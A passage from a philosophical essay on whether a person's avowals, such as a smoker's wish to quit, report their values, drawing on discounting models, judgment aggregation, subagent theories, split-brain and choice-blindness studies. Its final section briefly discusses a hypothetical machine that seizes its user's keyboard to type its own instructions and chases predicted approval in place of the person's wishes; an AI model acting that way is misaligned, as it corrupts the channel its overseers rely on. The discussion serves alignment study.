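Even a friend who would give in might be enough. If asking is embarrassing, Ana feels the embarrassment at once, so it counts in full. On these numbers, more than one unit of embarrassment would have reduced the cigarette's immediate value from 6 to less than 5 and kept her quiet. She did ask, so presumably she wasn't very embarrassed.

Ana probably knew that she would change her mind, because a person who expected to feel the same at eleven as at noon would have no reason to ask for help. Her friend can infer this from the request, but couldn't have inferred it from "I want to stop smoking" alone. But someone recruiting an ally also has a motive to exaggerate. If Ana adds that she doesn't even enjoy cigarettes any more, her friend should consider that she may be saying so to win support.

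The model also gives a reason to trust Ana's noon judgement. At noon she halves both the pleasure and the cost, so 3 against 5 is the same proportion as 6 against 10. At eleven she halves only the cost. Many economists infer that the long-range comparison is the one to respect. This is plausible for cigarettes, but the equation doesn't imply that giving the present extra weight is a mistake. That is a separate judgement, and, as Schelling noticed about himself, the person making it probably isn't craving anything at the time.

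### Ainslie and the bargain with tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has spent decades on the same reversals and thinks they have a different shape. In experiments with both animals and people, value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay, as Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, reports. A common way to write this is

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose that the cigarette at eleven is worth 6, that a clear chest at seven the next morning is worth 10, and that $k$ is 0.1 per hour. At noon the cigarette is worth about 2.9 to Ana and the clear chest about 3.4. At eleven they are worth 6 and about 5.6. The two values are equal at nine in the evening. So on this model Ana changes sides two hours before she has a cigarette in front of her, and a friend who checked on her at ten would already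 be talking to the opposition. If she discounted exponentially, losing the same percentage of value with each hour of delay, the ratio between the two rewards would never change and she would never switch.

Ainslie lists three consequences of this curve that experimenters have also found. Preferences reverse as a tempting reward gets close. Subjects choose in advance to limit their own later options. They are also less impulsive when they choose for a series of occasions at once than when they choose for each occasion separately.

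He bases his theory of willpower on the last of these findings, and the β model is enough to illustrate it. Taken alone, tonight's cigarette has a balance of +1 at eleven. But suppose Ana believes that if she smokes tonight she will smoke tomorrow, and if she refuses tonight she will refuse tomorrow. Tomorrow's cigarette lies wholly in the future, so it adds 0.5 × (6 − 10), or −2. The balance for the pair is −1, so she refuses. She has more at stake because she now treats tonight's choice as a test case for the following nights, though she is no more patient than before.

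Ainslie (2001), in *Breakdown of Will*, accordingly compares a person to a population of bargaining agents rather than a chain of command. Each evening's Ana would like to smoke that night and have all the later Anas abstain, but she can see that if she smokes, they probably will too. "I don't smoke on weeknights" states the terms of this bargain. Ana can say it sincerely even though, on any given night, she would prefer to break the bargain and have the others keep it. The bargain is also fragile, because if she can persuade herself that tonight is special, say because it is a colleague's birthday, smoking tonight no longer predicts smoking tomorrow and the balance returns to +1.

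Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, complains that the usual economic models leave out what happens while the temptation is present. Those that include willpower either treat it as a separate faculty with its own strength or rely on brain centres with incompatible goals, and he finds both assumptions questionable. Explaining willpower as a bargain between a person's selves on successive evenings requires neither assumption. The experiments support him on the shape of the discount curve and on the effect of choosing in series. They don't show that people keep their resolutions by anything much like bargaining, since someone might refuse a cigarette every night out of habit.

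### Three parts vote

Schelling and Ainslie divide Ana mainly by time. Her parts may also conflict at the same moment, and then asking for her opinion is roughly like asking a committee for its opinion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, examined what can go wrong when a committee tries to answer.

They started from a puzzle in law. A court of three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach. The second thinks the defendant broke the agreement, but that it wasn't a valid contract. The third thinks there was both a valid contract and a breach. A majority therefore finds that there was a valid contract, and a majority finds that there was a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. These majority findings are inconsistent even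 though each judge's own views are consistent.

The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose three of her parts affect whether she smokes a cigarette tonight. A part "votes" for a sentence if it would incline her to agree with that sentence if asked. Her long-range plan for her health votes for all three sentences below. Her craving leaves her aware of the harm but makes it seem no reason to hold back. Her habit, after years of smoking without obvious trouble, inclines her to think one more cigarette will make no difference.

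| | Smoking tonight would harm me | If it would harm me, I should refrain | I should refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range plan | yes | yes | yes |
| Craving | yes | no | no |
| Habit | no | yes | no |
| Majority | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

If Ana's answers follow the majority, they depend on which question her friend asks. She says yes when asked whether smoking tonight would harm her, and yes when asked whether she should refrain if it would, but no when asked simply whether she should refrain. She needn't be lying or confused in any of these answers. A friend who wants her to stop can ask about her reasons and draw the conclusion for her, while a friend who wants her to come out and smoke can ask only the last question.

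List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma and proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns groups that judge at least two independent claims, the conjunction of the two and its denial. They asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- it works for every combination of consistent individual opinions (universal domain);
- it gives no member's opinion extra weight (anonymity);
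- it treats every claim in the same way (systematicity).

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It can let the votes on the premises settle the conclusion, in which case Ana should refrain. It can appoint one member to decide. It can encourage its members to converge until their opinions line up along a single spectrum, and then majority voting will give consistent results. Or it can endorse only what every member accepts, which keeps it consistent but often leaves it without an opinion. In the table, Ana's parts don't all agree on any of the three sentences, so under that rule she would have no view on any of them.

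The theorem is less worrying for a person than for a court, because anonymity is much less attractive. Judges should have equal votes, but few people think that Ana's craving deserves as much weight as her plans. Plato and Watson would both put reason in charge, which amounts to appointing one member to decide. But the theorem does show that if we ask Ana about each matter separately and give all her inclinations equal weight, we can't expect her answers to form one point of view. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) shows a similar problem in AI systems, whose components can each make coherent forecasts that become incoherent when the system combines them.

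Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, applies the comparison to the single person. He argues that an integrated group can be akratic but a mere collection of people can't. He sees akrasia as a failure to achieve the unity that someone claims when speaking as an agent. When Ana says "I want to stop smoking", she speaks for all of herself, but by eleven it's clear that she hadn't secured the cooperation of all her parts. This resembles McGeer's view that an avowal carries an obligation to live up to it. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, points to a more modest way of speaking, in which people credit an attitude to "part of me" as well as to "me". He describes akrasia as acting on the less comprehensive of the two judgements. If Ana had said at eleven, "Part of me wants one," she would have told her friend more than she did by saying "Give me one".

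### A committee whose members all have vetoes

Suppose each member of a group can veto any change, instead of the group deciding by majority vote. John Wentworth studied such committees in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In a committee of two, one member likes pepperoni on a pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other likes mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If they have a pepperoni pizza, the pepperoni-lover vetoes swapping it for a mushroom one. If they have a mushroom pizza, the mushroom-lover vetoes the reverse swap. So the committee keeps whichever pizza it starts with.

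Its preferences are incomplete, because it prefers neither pizza to the other. This differs from indifference. An indifferent person would swap back and forth for nothing, while the committee refuses to swap in either direction. Economists write a related idea as a rule about sets of utility functions, in which an option $x$ is at least as good as $y$ only if every function agrees:

$$x\succeq y\quad\text{if and only if}\quad u_i(x)\ge u_i(y)\ \text{ for every } i$$

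*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's version for lotteries. It says that a person whose functions conflict "reserves a judgment" between the options.

Many arguments for treating rational agents as having a single utility function rely on the threat of exploitation. If an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can keep charging it a penny for each swap until it has no money left. Wentworth pointed out that this can't happen to the committee, because it only accepts swaps that leave no member worse off. A series of such swaps can't end with the same pizza and less money, since that would be worse for every member. He also argued that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options, even when the agent's preferences depend on how it reached its current state. The smallest number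 of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizzas.

Some of Ana's behaviour may well fit this description. Suppose she never buys cigarettes for the house but can't bring herself to throw out the packet in the drawer. One part of her blocks buying and another blocks throwing away. If her friend asks whether she wants cigarettes at home, there may be no hidden answer for her to report, because she would keep a packet that was already there but wouldn't buy one if there were none.

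This description doesn't fit Ana's evening, because a long-range plan with a veto would have blocked the cigarette at eleven. On the numbers used earlier, a shopkeeper could also exploit her. At noon she would pay him up to 2 units to lock her cigarettes away, if she didn't foresee what would happen later. At eleven she would pay him up to 1 unit to unlock them. He could collect nearly 3 units a day from her, and she would still smoke. So vetoes may explain the things Ana never gets round to changing, but to explain why her preference changes between noon and eleven, we need Schelling's selves taking turns.

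Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with persuading him that a committee with vetoes does lose something, because it misses gains that its members could make by contract. Their example gives two people these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

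Suppose John and David form a committee to choose a pizza, and either can veto a switch. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will sometimes allow the first switch and David will sometimes allow the second. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. By signing such contracts, the committee gradually fills in its missing preferences and comes to behave like a single agent with a single utility function.

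The new argument works only if the members agree about which offers are likely to come up, their bargaining does not break down, and they can bind themselves to a deal. Schelling thought the selves within a person find it hard to bind themselves. If he is right, Ana's preferences could stay incomplete for years even though all her parts would gain from a deal. The argument also depends on why a preference is missing. Somebody may have no preference between two jobs because she knows too little about them, in which case there are no members to make a deal.

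### When every member can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out in more detail when smaller agents can combine into a larger one to the benefit of them all. They built the theory to analyse neural networks, but they give humans as the standard example of agents with conflicting drives. They represent each agent by a list of probabilities, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. To combine the agents, they multiply the probabilities together, with weights $w_i$ that add up to one, and rescale the result by $Z$ so that it adds up to one too:

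$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

A member's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. The member gains by joining the group if its average score is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

With only two outcomes, such as smoking and not smoking, two members who differ can't both gain, because the combined probability always lies between theirs. If both favour not smoking, the one who favours it more strongly gets a lower chance of it. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

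With three outcomes, both parts can gain by combining. Suppose that one part of Ana puts 79 per cent on dinner with her friend, 20 per cent on smoking on the balcony and 1 per cent on going to the gym. Another part agrees about dinner but puts 20 per cent on the gym and 1 per cent on the balcony. With equal weights, the combination puts about 90 per cent on dinner and 5 per cent on each of the others. Each part's average score rises from about −0.554 to −0.528, because dinner, which both like best, has become more likely, even though each part has given up most of the probability it put on its second choice.

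Logarithmic scores are a natural choice for a neural network, since it is trained to raise them, but there is no particular reason to think they measure how well things go for a craving. Still, the contrast between two options and three seems to apply to people. A request such as "Don't give me a cigarette tonight" leaves only yes or no, so some part of Ana is bound to lose. Her friend might have more success suggesting a third option, such as dinner.

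The other theorems are less encouraging. Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of agents can't combine in a way that benefits every member, no matter how much weight each one gets. They also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of the agent's parts loses. For example, Ana might be glad she joined a stop-smoking class even though part of her is worse off.

### Little people, and where the division stops

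An obvious objection is that this account explains a person by putting smaller people inside her. We wanted to know how Ana can want a cigarette and also want to refuse it. If the answer is that she contains a committee whose members want things, hold opinions and strike bargains, we seem to have made no progress, because we then have to explain how each member does that.

Daniel Dennett's reply is that little people are harmless in a theory as long as each is simpler than the person they make up. In the discounting model, noon Ana and eleven Ana are Ana herself at two times, with the same payoffs and the same β, rather than little people inside her. A craving that only makes harm seem unimportant is much simpler than Ana. Wentworth's committee members are more suspect, since each has a complete set of preferences and never makes a mistake, which nobody would say of Ana. But he uses them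 to represent behaviour, and a single person with an unusual preference for whatever pizza she already had would accept and refuse the same swaps as the committee.

When pressed, Schelling insisted only that it is useful, for some purposes, to regard people *as if* they were several rival selves. But he added that the more he thought about it, the less reason he saw to rule out that they literally are, given how much body chemistry can change what someone wants. Split-brain cases have persuaded some philosophers that a few people literally are several selves.

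One test of whether a part of a person is an agent in its own right is whether it adjusts what it does when its actions start to have different effects. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) develops a causal account of when a group counts as a single rational agent. It also gives a first theorem about when a group can't, using the idea of an independent mechanism, which can stay the same however the mechanisms around it change. Ana as a whole adjusts readily. If her friend proved unreliable, she would ask somebody else. It is less clear that her craving adjusts. Schelling reports a suggestion by the philosopher Jon Elster that usually only one of the selves plans ahead and sets traps, while the other is absorbed in the present. If that is true of Ana, one of her selves is a strategist and the other is only an obstacle, so "game" is too strong a word for what goes on between them.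 Elster took this difference as a reason to regard the planner as the authentic self. That would favour Ana at noon, but in a person who carefully plans her own starvation, it would also favour the self that plans it.

The mathematics also sets no natural limit on how finely a person can be divided into agents. If Ana consists of a planner and a craving, perhaps the craving consists of a wish for nicotine and a wish for something to do with her hands, and each of those divides further. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model can be split into as many distinct subagents as we like, which together produce exactly the same behaviour. Order dimension does give the smallest number of members that a committee with vetoes needs to reproduce Ana's choices, but those members may not correspond to anything in her head. So anyone who says that Ana has three parts needs evidence beyond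 her choices, for instance that a drug weakens one inclination and leaves the others alone.

A group of interacting agents can also count as one larger agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which this happens. The channels through which the members affect each other are then inside the larger agent, and only the channels that connect the group to the outside world form its boundary. A message between members is therefore something like a thought in the larger agent.

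The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts the consequence for persons. In *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014), she criticises List and Pettit for believing in group agents while still treating individual human beings as the natural persons. She argues that nobody starts out rationally unified, and that unity always takes effort and will. If she is right, the boundary of Ana's body doesn't determine how many agents are involved in her evening. Ana and her friend formed a plan together at noon, and while they both worked at it, they may have been more unified with each other than Ana at noon was with Ana at eleven.

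## The speaking part as an interpreter of the rest

If Ana contains several agents, her friend can still talk only to the one that speaks. According to interpreter theories, this part has to infer from the outside what the others are doing, and it may also have an interest in making Ana look good. On this view, when Ana says "I want to stop smoking", the speaking part is guessing what she wants, or perhaps trying to improve how others see her.

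### A robot that shoots at blue

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) with a robot that has a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeping the camera round, and fires whenever the amount of blue in the picture passes a threshold. Anybody watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But if someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, the robot keeps firing through the hologram and ignores the grey projector. If someone fits a colour-reversing lens to its camera, it does nothing to stop them and starts shooting at yellow things.

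Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human intelligence. The module can't read the robot's program and knows the robot only by watching it act, so it concludes that its goal is to get rid of blue things. Once the lens is on, it sees itself shooting yellow things, feels ashamed, and wonders why it has lost the will to continue. When it asks for advice, one adviser says that it contains two agents who ought to make peace, and another says that it only ever cared about status. Alexander finds some truth in these explanations but thinks the basic mistake was to credit the robot with a goal at all, because the robot just finds something that looks blue and shoots it.

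If Ana were built like this, she would have a habit of smoking in company after dinner and an aversion to her morning cough, and "I want to stop" would be her talking part's theory of the aversion. Her dismay the next morning would resemble the module's shame about the yellow things.

One reader of the post replied that people, unlike the robot, care what they really want and have some extra machinery for thinking about it. We don't have to infer a person's goals from her automatic behavior, because we can ask her to think about them. She might answer that she isn't sure and would like to defer to a wiser version of herself. On this reply, the module's opinion matters because the module is the only part that can consider the question. Another reader imagined a robot that gives this same thoughtful answer and then goes back to zapping blue. It is hard to say that such a robot values what its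 module describes, so being able to consider the question can't be enough.

Other readers objected that the example denies speech any influence on action. The module has no connection to the laser, so it can observe what the robot does but not change it. But Ana's talking part asked a friend at noon to refuse her, which might well have changed what happened at eleven. If the module could ask a bystander to remove the lens or unplug the projector, the robot would behave much more like something that wanted less blue. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the analogy, though a module with some influence could still be badly wrong about its machine.

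### The press secretary

The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban, in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), compares the speaking self to a government's press secretary. A press secretary presents the government's actions in a good light, but she doesn't make policy or attend every meeting. Her colleagues may prefer her not to know about a scandal, so that she can deny it sincerely. Kurzban thinks the mind consists of many specialised systems, and that the one that talks receives whatever information helps it make a good impression. Unlike Lackey's tobacco spokesperson, who knows that she speaks for someone else, the speaking self mistakes itself for the one in charge.

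Someone who guesses will be wrong wherever her information is poor, whether or not the error flatters her, while someone who advertises will be wrong mostly in her own favour. If Ana was guessing at noon, her friend should ask how much information she had. If she was advertising, what she gains from looking like a person who is about to give up matters more.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

The most famous evidence for an interpreter comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. It also controls the right hand and receives what the eyes see to the right of centre, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what they see to the left.

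In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Michael Gazzaniga describes the key experiment, which he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a bird's foot to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right, and asked the patient to point to related pictures. The right hand chose a chicken and the left hand a shovel. They then asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow scene, but the patient answered at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. This is confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own conduct. Gazzaniga called the mechanism that produces it the interpreter.

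He thinks it operates in everybody. In another experiment, a light appears at the top of a screen on a random 80 per cent of trials, and people have to guess where it will appear next. They look for a pattern and are right about 68 per cent of the time, which is what they would score by guessing "top" on a random 80 per cent of trials:

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

In a guessing task where the answer is "top" 80 per cent of the time, rats tend to guess "top" every time, and so does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern instead, and patients offer a theory of the pattern when asked.

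The patient with the shovel had to guess because surgery had cut off the information. The experiment shows how smoothly a speaker can fill a gap in their information, but Ana's brain is intact, so we can't tell from it how many such gaps she has.

In *Divided minds and the nature of persons*, Parfit (1987) took these patients to have two streams of consciousness, and used them to argue that no indivisible self holds anybody's experiences together. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-minds view in *Split brain* (2017). As the classic account predicts, their two patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But the patients could report that something had appeared on the left, and could often identify it, whether they answered in words or with either hand. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

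Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz suggested instead that one hemisphere signals to the other through small movements of the eyes or face, which they call cross-cueing. Pinto's group answered that such cues carry too little information. Members of both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), which also considers nerve connections deeper in the brain that surgeons leave intact. They agreed that the evidence couldn't yet settle whether these patients have one mind or two.

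A later experiment is more directly about self-knowledge. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues asked a patient called DDC whether two shapes were the same. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, and was highly confident on 21 per cent of those trials. With one shape on each side, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials and remarked that this version was much easier. People with intact brains generally find it easier because the shapes are nearer the centre of their view. DDC seems to have described how the task ought to feel rather than how well he was doing.

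The newest results favour the classic account. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients whose corpus callosum was completely severed and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, an experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers out of the patient's sight, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other. Guessing would succeed 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

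| Patient | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|
| NR (complete cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT (partial cut) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ also failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly. Her remark about her vision looks like a product of the interpreter, but it is one anecdote, and several of the tests had very few trials. At a March 2026 symposium, listed in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients had done Pinto's 2017 task with eye-tracking and showed no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan defended the single-agent view at the same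 session.

Ana's friend doesn't have to decide how many minds there are. Even a single mind could explain an action without knowing its cause, and two psychologists have argued that people with intact brains do this all the time.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because they were used to looking at everything before deciding. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. A study of 378 people judging nightgowns also found an effect of position.

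In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pair "ocean–moon" was expected to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such tests, memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

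People also credited influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said that it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have added to the impact for them too. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were relying on a shared theory about what moves readers. On their account, people explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible, as when a man says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit him.

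Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. Other psychologists complained that the pair never defined the processes people supposedly can't observe, and that related studies from Nisbett's group used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one of those studies found evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings by feel without knowing that their position had biased the comparison.

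The detergent figures support a similar caution. If 10 per cent of students would have named Tide anyway, the words account for only about half of the 20 per cent who named it after learning them. Some of the others may have been right to give their mothers as the reason.

None of these mistakes is especially flattering. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose tasks that gave people little reason to defend their self-image, so the results look more like guessing than self-promotion. Kurzban might prefer the experiments of Bibb Latané and John Darley, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss. People were less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses were present, and insisted that the others hadn't influenced them. But outsiders who heard the experiments described, and had no failure of their own to excuse, also predicted that the other witnesses would make no difference.

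### Defending an answer you didn't give

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was very famous but that no experimental programme had continued its work. Their own method for doing so was choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what somebody has chosen for something else and asks them to explain their choice. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and many then explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

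Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with statements on a paper survey, some about general principles and some about issues then in the news. The experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements. As the volunteer turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard lifted off a slip of paper, leaving the reversed statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale might now appear to have agreed that they should. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of the volunteers accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

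The same group tried this on Swedish voters during the 2010 election campaign (published in 2013). They altered answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, so that each voter's total fell on the other side. Voters noticed at most 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent of them endorsed the altered total. Afterwards, up to 48 per cent were willing to consider switching coalitions. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran an Argentine version in which people also accepted altered answers, but they found no change in how participants intended to vote. Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived.

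Part of the effect may come from hasty introspection. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the task with photographs, people detected about a third of the swaps. They detected about 80 per cent after an interviewer helped them retrace how they had chosen. This suggests that people can often access their reasons but don't usually make the effort.

Choice blindness comes closer to values than the stockings do, because people who defend both sides of a question within ten minutes can't be accurately reporting one firm conviction both times. But they had what looked like a record of their opinion in their own handwriting, which most of us would trust over a vague memory. Their first answer might have been accurate and the second a mistake about what they had said, or they might have had no settled opinion about email surveillance until somebody asked. Ana has been thinking about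 her smoking for some time, so if her friend told her at one o'clock that she had asked for more cigarettes at noon, she would probably object.

### Wrong about the cause, right about the value

People often use these experiments to argue both that we misreport the causes of our actions and that we misreport our values. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least when the real cause is hard to notice or seems implausible, but the second claim needs separate evidence.

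Suppose Ana says she asked for a cigarette because she had had a bad day, when in fact she asked because somebody at the next table lit one. She is wrong about the cause, as the shoppers were, but her mistake has no bearing on whether she wants to stop smoking. A claim about a cause concerns what produced one action on one occasion, whereas most theories would check a claim about her values against her judgements, her policies or her conduct over months. People can even type messages without knowing that they are writing them, but this mistake about an action doesn't show that they misjudge what matters to them.

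Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They denied only that people can observe the processes that produce them. The shopper who says "I like this pair best" may be correct, even though her explanation about the knit is wrong.

Still, Nisbett and Wilson's article contains some evidence that people can fail to report an attitude itself, and not merely its cause. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of them, while playing what they said was the sound of each person's own heartbeat. The heartbeat stayed calm when the snakes appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were just noise, but they didn't report being any less afraid. In most of the comparable studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, behaviour also changed while reports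 of feelings or motives didn't. This shows a failure to report an attitude only if the changed behaviour reflected a changed attitude. The studies also concerned passing states such as fear and pain, and applying their results to something like valuing one's health requires a further argument.

People's mistakes about why they acted can also affect what they say they value. "I turned it down because I want to stop" is partly a claim about a cause, so Ana could be wrong about it in the same way as the shoppers. If she concludes that she must strongly want to stop, when she actually refused because the cigarette was a menthol, she has based an avowal on a false explanation. The stocking and shovel experiments don't measure how often this happens or how well avowals predict conduct.

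### Avowals that make themselves true

An avowal that starts as a guess may become more accurate because the speaker has made it. Like Dennett's diner, Ana has a new reason to make her words true once she has said them, and the embarrassment of smoking in front of her friend may make her refuse a cigarette at eleven. If she refuses often enough, her habits and her friends' expectations will change, and "I want to stop smoking" will describe her much better than it did when she first said it.

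Experiments offer some support. Nisbett and Wilson describe studies in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards what they had written. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell found that such people misremembered their earlier opinion as matching the new one, so they didn't notice the change. The traditional explanation was that people who freely choose to write the essay change their minds to justify it. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found that having a choice made no significant difference. But people who had argued against their opinion ended up closer to the view they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral.

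Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in choice blindness experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants who accepted altered political answers as their own still leaned towards them a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also argued for the altered view. So giving reasons for an opinion they didn't hold can help people adopt it. People interested in politics were no better at catching the changes.

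Saying something can also take the place of doing it. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) found that students worked less towards a career goal after someone noticed their intention to pursue it, perhaps because the recognition already felt like progress. Ana might enjoy her friend's approval at noon and feel she had done enough for the day.

An avowal that comes true may still have been false when the person made it. Suppose that at noon Ana didn't value stopping, but by the following spring she does, partly because she kept saying so. Her friend was right to take the noon remark seriously, though wrong to take it as a report. The same process can work against her. If she had told her friend at noon that she was one of those people who will never give up, and had found good arguments for it, she might have made that true instead.

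## Which physical process counts as the person's speech

Interpreter theorists disagree about whether Ana's remark at noon was a report, a guess or an advertisement, but they all assume the words were hers, since they came out of her mouth. If she had sent a text message instead, her friend would have assumed that she had typed it. Yet it is surprisingly hard to name the physical process between the brain and the screen that carries what a person says, even though we might expect physics or physiology to identify it.

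### A cat on the keyboard

John Wentworth denies that any physical process counts as the person's speech. His 2019 post, *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, imagines a machine built to infer what a person wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the machine treats the result as the person's wishes. The engineers add a filter that removes the cat's typing, but it also removes some confusing but important messages from the person. The machine might also take control of the keyboard and type its own instructions.

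Wentworth concludes that no physical channel carries everything a person says and nothing else. If Ana's fingers are cold and she texts "gvie me noe", a filter strict enough to block a cat stepping on the keys may block her message too, while a looser one lets the cat's through. Wentworth thinks voice recognition would be only slightly better. A microphone picks up the television, for instance, and misses a nod. He also doesn't think it would help to make the machine uncertain about where the channel is, because that assumes there is a channel to find.

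One reader of the post replied that the real problem is tampering. People can build a channel, but not one that nobody could ever interfere with, so they can't be sure that everything in it comes from one source. The reader linked this to the possibility that, in our physics, the surroundings can always eventually break into a sealed region, however good its walls are.

This explains the cat and the scheming machine, but even when a perfectly secure channel shows that a signal came from a person, we still have to work out whether she was saying something. Suppose Ana is alone in a sealed room with a keyboard that nobody else can touch. She leans on it with her elbow, then copies out a threatening letter that somebody sent her. All of the typing comes from Ana, but she hasn't threatened anyone or told anyone anything. When she then shouts through the door that she wants to come out, she is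 saying something, but the keyboard doesn't register it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that common sense already handles such cases. Toddlers often take things too literally and learn not to, and he saw no obvious reason why a machine couldn't learn the same. There would also be an incentive for it to learn this, because common sense improves predictions. If someone says that a restaurant gave them a million packets of hot sauce, a listener who takes this literally will badly overestimate how many they got. Shah expected that machines that follow instructions in ordinary language would probably use the same common sense to interpret those instructions.

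Wentworth answered that common sense helps only if the machine is already trying to serve the person rather than the device. Any clever machine could detect that a sudden run of random symbols didn't come from a person, but this wouldn't matter if its goal were to satisfy whatever arrives from the keyboard. Wentworth also doubted that training would ensure the machine tries to serve the person, since a machine that learns to predict typed approval as accurately as possible will predict what is typed, whatever the person wants. Shah accepted this about a perfect predictor, but he didn't expect training to produce one, because predicting what somebody wants is much easier than simulating the whole room.

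Shah's forecast has held up well in simple cases. Chatbots now routinely treat a string of stray letters as a slip and ask what the user meant. But they learned this from people, and even sensible people have sometimes been badly wrong about who was speaking.

### A steadied hand

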